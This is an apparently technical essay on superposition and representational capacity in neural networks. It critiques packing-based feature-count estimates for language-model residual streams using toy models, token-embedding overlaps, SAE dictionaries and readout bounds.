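In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its task was to return x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix mapped each input to its own unit vector in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons, leaving the neurons to compute ReLU(x). Computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50 would give a squared error of 0.0833 per feature, after dividing by the activation probability. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike.

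Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the random vectors. Because the vectors overlap slightly, the residual connection mixes a little of each input into the others, and the neurons can lower the loss by correcting this. Their actual task is to produce

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that ignores half the functions. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without, its advantage immediately disappeared. Increasing the size of M improved the loss up to a point and then made it worse.

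The earlier bound on linear readouts explains much of this. It applies whatever the neurons compute, because the network's last step is a linear map from 50 neurons to 100 outputs. Without mixing, the total squared error is therefore at least 50σ², where σ² is the variance of each correct output. If each input is active 2 percent of the time, this minimum is less than 1 percent below the error from ignoring half the functions, so no training method could have done clearly better than ignoring half of them.

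Mixing lowers the minimum loss because some combinations of the outputs then vary less than others, and leaving those out adds less to the loss. For a symmetric M, mixing multiplies the variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 + 2λ + 2λ², which is below 1 when λ is between −1 and 0. For 100 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is about 0.057, close to the loss of the trained network. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons mainly used the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, as this calculation predicts. They did not fully work out how the network reached its solution.

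Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Their network has 50 ReLU neurons and must return ReLU(x) for 100 inputs, each active 2 percent of the time. It learned half the functions and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. A hundred errors of 0.1 give the same total squared error as one error of 1, but only a hundredth of the total fourth-power error. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect.

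By the fourth-power measure, ignoring half the functions gives a loss 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant to the neglected outputs reduces this only to 26 times. In the trained network, each input has a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. To test whether these sets identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another with a set of the same size. The largest output then always belonged to the second input. They also built networks by hand with sets of five neurons, and the best had a loss only 12 percent higher than the trained network's.

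This is good evidence that the trained network computes in superposition, with shared sets of neurons much like those in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. But whether it has computed 100 functions depends on the error measure. The rank argument implies that its total squared error is at most 1 percent lower than that of a network that ignores half of the functions. The trained network returns only about 0.81 of the correct value for an active input, which reduces interference on the inactive ones.

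Some network designs can compute in superposition even when trained with squared error. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output absolute values, and it shared neurons between features. The linear bound didn't apply because the network had a ReLU on its outputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports another example, in which a single ReLU layer trained on all pairwise ANDs learned a dense circuit.

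The trained examples are still far from the theoretical limits. The 50 neurons compute only 100 functions, whereas d² would be 2,500. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* repeats the comparison between squared and fourth-power error with up to 400 neurons, but with at most four features per neuron.

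## How far can packing arguments support a capacity estimate for a real residual stream?

To turn a packing bound into a number of features for a particular model, we need to know how much overlap the model tolerates. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates this from token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary. The method has three steps:

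1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of token embeddings. In many models most similarities are close to zero, with a longer tail of positive values for related tokens such as "cat" and "cats".
2. Use the mean plus two standard deviations as the tolerance μ. Guha intends this value to separate accidental similarity from meaningful similarity.
3. Put μ and the width d into a formula for the number of nearly orthogonal directions.

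Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.0645. The usual Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula gives 8 directions with the standard constant, or 277 with a constant that Guha fitted to random vectors, although the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Guha therefore used gradient descent to spread out sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors, recorded the largest overlap that remained in each set, and fitted a new formula:

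m = d exp(dμ²/1.293).

Unlike the usual formula, this one correctly gives d directions when no overlap is allowed. A version with four fitted constants gives 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. The token embeddings and the separate vectors the model uses to score the next token take up about 64,000 of them, leaving the rest available for features.

Guha analysed 45 models. The tolerance is below 0.1 in 31 of them and above 0.2 in the other 14, nearly all of which use the same vectors to read tokens in and to score the next token. For a tolerance of 0.25 in 2,048 dimensions, the formula gives 2 × 10²⁰ directions, so Guha treats the capacity of these 14 models as indeterminate. The table shows five of the other 31, with the tolerance that random vectors would have.

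| Model | Dimensions | Tolerance | Tolerance of random vectors | Estimated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 40 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 44 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

### A typical overlap in place of the largest

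In the formula, μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, but the mean plus two standard deviations is well below that maximum. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, about 2 percent of pairs exceed this lower value, which is roughly 12 million pairs for the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B.

Because of this mismatch, the estimate is weak evidence of how many vectors a space can hold. Random vectors have overlaps with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so their tolerance is 2/√d. In 4,096 dimensions the tolerance is 0.031 and the formula gives a capacity of about 90,000, whether there are ten thousand vectors or a billion.

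The mismatch also undermines the reason for the new formula. The figure of 277 is the number of random vectors that fit if no pair may overlap by more than 0.0645. The 32,000 embeddings don't meet that condition, so comparing their number with 277 doesn't show that training packs vectors more tightly than chance. By Guha's measure, the embeddings of Llama 2 7B overlap twice as much as random vectors would.

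Among the models with low tolerances, wider ones tend to have lower tolerances, but the tolerance of random vectors also falls with width. Guha suggests that large models may give up capacity for more reliable retrieval, among other possible explanations. However, the three Llama 3.1 models, from narrowest to widest, have tolerances of 1.8, 2.0 and 3.1 times the random value, so in this family the embeddings of wider models are further from orthogonal relative to random vectors of the same width.

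Guha's formula describes the sets of vectors that gradient descent found. Better sets exist, so the estimate is also not an upper bound, although Guha calls it one. The Kerdock construction fits 8.4 million directions into 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 0.0156, while Guha's formula gives about 9,000 at that tolerance. The construction also holds more than the 6.4 million directions estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, although that estimate allows 3.5 times as much overlap.

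### Small changes in tolerance

The count is so sensitive to the tolerance that the choice of two standard deviations largely determines it. If the mean similarity in Llama 2 7B is close to zero, one standard deviation gives about 100,000 directions and three give about 60 billion, compared with 40 million for two.

The capacity estimate also depends on the choice of formula. Guha's one-constant and four-constant formulas both fit the optimised vectors well, with average errors of 8 and 5 percent in the predicted overlap. For Llama 2 7B, however, the one-constant formula gives 2.2 billion directions, more than 50 times as many as the four-constant formula. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the 32,000 vectors in the largest fitted set.

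Guha warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them to compare models, but comparisons are unreliable too. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, yet the estimate gives the older model 190 million times as many directions. Guha regards Llama 2 70B as an exception, probably due to some peculiarity of its training or architecture.

### Embeddings in place of features

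Guha's main argument for using embeddings is that they share a space with the features. Every layer reads from the residual stream through inner products, so the same geometry limits both. Guha hypothesizes that what holds for embeddings also holds for features, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

A token's stream starts with a single embedding from the vocabulary, so embeddings don't interfere with one another as features do in later layers, where many are active at once. Large overlaps between embeddings could therefore be harmless even in a model where overlaps between features must be small.

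Embeddings may also be sums of features. Guha suggests that the vectors for "cat" and "dog" both have a positive component along a direction for "animal". If so, their overlap reflects what the two words have in common, and we can't use it to measure how much interference the model tolerates between unrelated features.

The tolerance also depends on whether it is estimated from the input or output vectors. In models with separate vectors for each, Guha found that a token's two vectors are nearly at right angles and that the similarities within the two sets have noticeably different distributions. The argument from shared geometry applies equally to both sets because they occupy the same space.

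High similarity between embeddings doesn't imply low capacity either, as the construction with nearly parallel representation vectors showed. Gemma 2 2B is one of the models that Guha leaves indeterminate, yet researchers have trained a dictionary of more than a million latents on it.

### Forty million directions and no active count

Even if 40 million were the right number of directions for Llama 2 7B, we could not infer from it how many features the model could use, because the calculation does not include the number of features active at once. At an overlap of 0.0645 and a permitted error of 0.5, the kμ condition guarantees correct readout for at most seven active features.

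Typical inputs allow more. Suppose the layer stores 40 million features along evenly spread directions, with 100 active at value 1. A threshold of 0.5 would detect nearly all of the active features, but it would also falsely detect about 27,000 inactive ones. With ten active features, there would be almost no false detections, even though the packing estimate is the same in both cases.

### Overlaps in released dictionaries

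Researchers can measure overlaps more directly in the directions that SAEs learn. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* measures overlaps in 40 published matrices, 24 of which are from SAEs (11 trained on Qwen models, 3 on Pythia-160m and 10 on SmolLM2-135M). The other 16 contain the directions along which neurons in LFM2.5-350M write to the residual stream, though the paper sometimes describes these as sparse autoencoders too.

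For each direction, the paper calculates the linear probe that reads it as 1 and picks up as little as possible from the others. If A is the matrix of unit directions, the squared overlaps that remain for feature i add up to

1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ.

The leverages hᵢ add up to d, so the average interference is lowest when every leverage is d/m. This minimum is the one given by the rank argument behind the Welch bound. The paper reports each matrix's average squared overlap as a multiple of this minimum.

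Matrices of random directions with the same shapes score between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 published matrices score higher, from 1.0055 to 1.2018, and the lowest and highest scores both come from SAEs. The highest score means only 20 percent more squared interference than the minimum, but an increase of that size on every feature in the running example would raise the number of false detections in a 4,096-dimensional layer from 690 to about 1,760 per input.

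A control experiment suggests the excess comes from what the model has learned. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, trained SAEs in the same way on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights. Across ten layers, the SAEs for the random copy scored 1.0038 to 1.0065, while those for the trained model scored 1.0105 to 1.1351. This appears to be the only such pair of models. Dictionary size made little difference on Pythia-160m, where the score was 1.067 with about 4,000 latents and 1.073 with about 65,000.

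A low score doesn't show that a dictionary is good. Tropp's duplicated orthogonal basis, for example, would score exactly 1. Latents that never activate also affect the score, because they still have directions.

The paper also calculates how many features must be active before some combination is certain to make every linear readout with a threshold fail. In the published matrices this happens at 13 to 45 active features, which is 4 to 40 fewer than for random directions of the same shape. The SAEs have 50 or 64 active latents per token, so neither they nor the random directions can offer a worst-case guarantee at that level of activity. The calculation finds the worst combination for the worst feature and doesn't measure how often such combinations occur in text.

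Directions also depend on the training loss. The same paper reports results from 400 small networks trained on the ReLU(x) task from the previous section. The table covers networks with 400 neurons and 800 features. Its last column gives the largest number of active features for which a linear readout with a threshold can detect every feature in every combination.

| Directions | Squared overlap relative to minimum | Active features |
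|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fourth power of the error | 1.0001 | 10 |
| Random | 1.0025 | 8 |
| Trained on squared error | 32.3 | 1 |

Training with squared error gives some features much shorter vectors than others, so other features easily mask them. This fits the earlier finding that such networks ignore about half their inputs. The fourth-power loss does better than random directions, but its advantage shrinks from 42 percent with 50 neurons to 18 percent with 400. A packing count for 400 dimensions would be the same for all three rows.

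### Loss and width

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) proposes that interference is linked to language model performance. In toy models that represent most of their features in superposition, two feature directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. Squared error depends on the squared overlaps, so the loss falls as 1/d. In a model with 1,000 features in 63 dimensions, the loss was also roughly proportional to how often features were active.

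This agrees with the earlier formula for the variance of interference, k/d. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for real language models, close to the predicted 1. They consider the connection plausible but say no one has yet established the mechanism.

Even if the mechanism is right, we can't infer the number of features in a model from the scaling law. When features far outnumber dimensions, the mean squared overlap between well-spread directions is about 1/d, however many directions there are. A model with a million features and one with a billion would both show a loss proportional to 1/d if they had the same number active. The law suggests that interference declines smoothly as models get wider, with no sudden improvement at the width where all the features fit.

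### Counting latents

Another approach is to count what an SAE finds. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, adjust the count for how much each latent is used. They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and define the effective number of features as

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If 1,000 latents have equal shares of the activation, the effective number of features is 1,000. If 100 latents split 90 percent of the activation equally and another 10,000 split the rest equally, the effective number is about 220. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at some point. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 times the number of neurons.

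By the rank argument, exact linear readout of all 10,100 features in the example would take 10,100 dimensions if the features are independent, however rarely most of them occur. For this kind of readout, the result is therefore not the number of neurons a layer would need to avoid interference, which is how the paper interprets it. The measure also depends only on the relative shares, so it is the same whether 1 or 100 latents are active at a time.

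The feature count from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works better for comparing networks than for estimating the capacity of one. On toy models with 20 known features and 5 neurons, it correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights. In another test, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, but only if the penalty on active latents was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the SAE kept splitting features into smaller ones. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings.

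They also found no superposition in small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence: these networks never stored more features than dimensions. Compressing the residual stream to fewer dimensions than the number of effective features made the networks lose features and eventually fail. The authors think the likely reason is that the features in these tasks are not sparse.

The size of a dictionary is even weaker evidence of the number of features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

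| Latents | Dead latents | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The number in use rose more than elevenfold, although the model stayed the same. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. There are several reasons not to read any of these sizes as a feature count:

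- The size that gave the lowest loss grew with the computing budget, so it depended on how much the researchers could spend.
- A larger dictionary can split one feature into several, as well as find features that a smaller one missed.
- Some dead latents may represent features that occur less than once in 10 million tokens.
- The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 percent may contain features that no latent represents.

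Templeton and colleagues say their set of features is incomplete. Also, a good score on standard tests doesn't prove that the latents are the model's own features. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations.

### One example, many widths

The running example shows how much the required width depends on what the layer has to do. Every row of the table is for a million features, and 100 of them are active in all but one row.

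| Requirement | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| One active feature, random directions | 220 |
| Enough to determine the active set, with exact arithmetic and unlimited search | 200 |
| Basis pursuit on nearly all inputs, no noise | 1,300 |
| Basis pursuit on every input, no noise | 3,100 |
| One-step readout with about 690 false detections per input | 4,096 |
| One-step readout of a typical input, 1 percent chance of any error | 15,300 |
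| One-step readout of every input, values of 1 | at least 9,700 |
| One-step readout of every input, values from −1 to 1 | at least 38,000 |
| The same, with Kerdock directions | 65,536 |
| The same, with random directions | 830,000 |
| One dimension per feature | 1,000,000 |
| A deep logical circuit, without constants or logarithms | 100,000,000 |

The first row is the packing argument. With one active feature and a permitted error of 0.5, the directions may overlap by up to 0.5, and a million random directions fit in about 220 dimensions. In the other rows, the features' directions differ only in how well they are spread. The differences between rows come mainly from the number of active features, the decoder, which inputs must work, and whether later layers have to compute with the result.

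Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width grows as k² in Garg and colleagues' bound for linear readout of every input, but only as k for basis pursuit and in Vompa's bound for a typical input. The number of features stays at a million in the next table.

| Active features | False detections in 4,096 dimensions | Basis pursuit, nearly all inputs | One-step readout, typical input | One-step readout, every input |
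|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost none | 170 | 1,500 | at least 400 |
| 50 | 3 | 720 | 7,600 | at least 9,900 |
| 100 | 690 | 1,300 | 15,300 | at least 38,000 |
| 300 | 32,000 | 3,400 | 45,900 | at least 265,000 |

Published SAEs for large models have between about 50 and 300 active latents per token. If the true number of active features is in this range, the number of false detections in a 4,096-dimensional layer could be anywhere from 3 to 32,000.

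Storing 100 million features instead of one million, with k fixed at 100, raises the width needed for a typical input only from 15,300 to about 19,000, whereas tripling the number of active features triples the width and halving the permitted error quadruples it.

### What a defensible estimate would need

A capacity estimate for a real model would have to specify at least six things that a packing count leaves out. For each one, the table gives an example of how much it matters and shows what researchers can measure today.

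| Input | Effect in the running example | What we can measure now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active features | Going from 50 to 100 raises false detections from 3 to 690 | Active SAE latents, a number that depends on the training settings |
| Feature values | With ten strong and ninety weak features, detecting the weak ones causes 41,000 false detections | Strengths of SAE latents, if the latents match the features |
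| Noise | Noise equal to 35 percent of the variance raises false detections from 690 to 4,900 | The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct |
| Co-occurrence | An average overlap of 0.005 among active features shifts readouts by 0.5 | How often SAE latents are active together |
| Decoder | Basis pursuit needs 1,300 dimensions and one-step readout 15,300 | The weights of later layers, but not how several layers work together |
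| Error measure | Accepting 690 false detections lowers the width from 15,300 to 4,096 | The rise in the model's loss when we change its activations |

The error measure is the easiest to settle, because researchers can replace a layer's activations and see how much worse the model's predictions get. They can also inspect the weights that read from the layer. Neither method requires a complete list of features.

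The first four inputs depend on a list of the model's features. An SAE supplies such a list, but it may split or merge features. Its reconstruction error is also hard to interpret. The noise figure in the table treats all of this error as random and evenly spread over 4,096 dimensions, but some of it probably consists of features the SAE missed.

A capacity estimate based on SAE measurements therefore depends on the dictionary. It could still be useful if researchers repeated it with dictionaries of different sizes and levels of sparsity and the results stayed within a narrow range. Published values for the active count already range from 50 to 300, which is too wide.

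Guha suggests measuring overlaps in the activations of later layers to test whether the tolerance taken from embeddings also holds there. That would address one weakness of the estimate, but it would still give only a number of directions, not how many are active at once.

### Room for directions

Packing arguments do show that current models have plenty of room for nearly orthogonal directions. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 34 million directions. If we draw that many at random in 4,096 dimensions, a typical pair overlaps by 1/64, the same as with a million directions, and the closest pair overlaps by only about 0.12.

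Adding a direction also causes no interference until its feature is active. With 100 active features, the typical interference on any one readout is the same whether the layer stores a million features or 34 million. Capacity is limited by how much simultaneous activity the readout can tolerate and by the weights needed to compute and use each feature.
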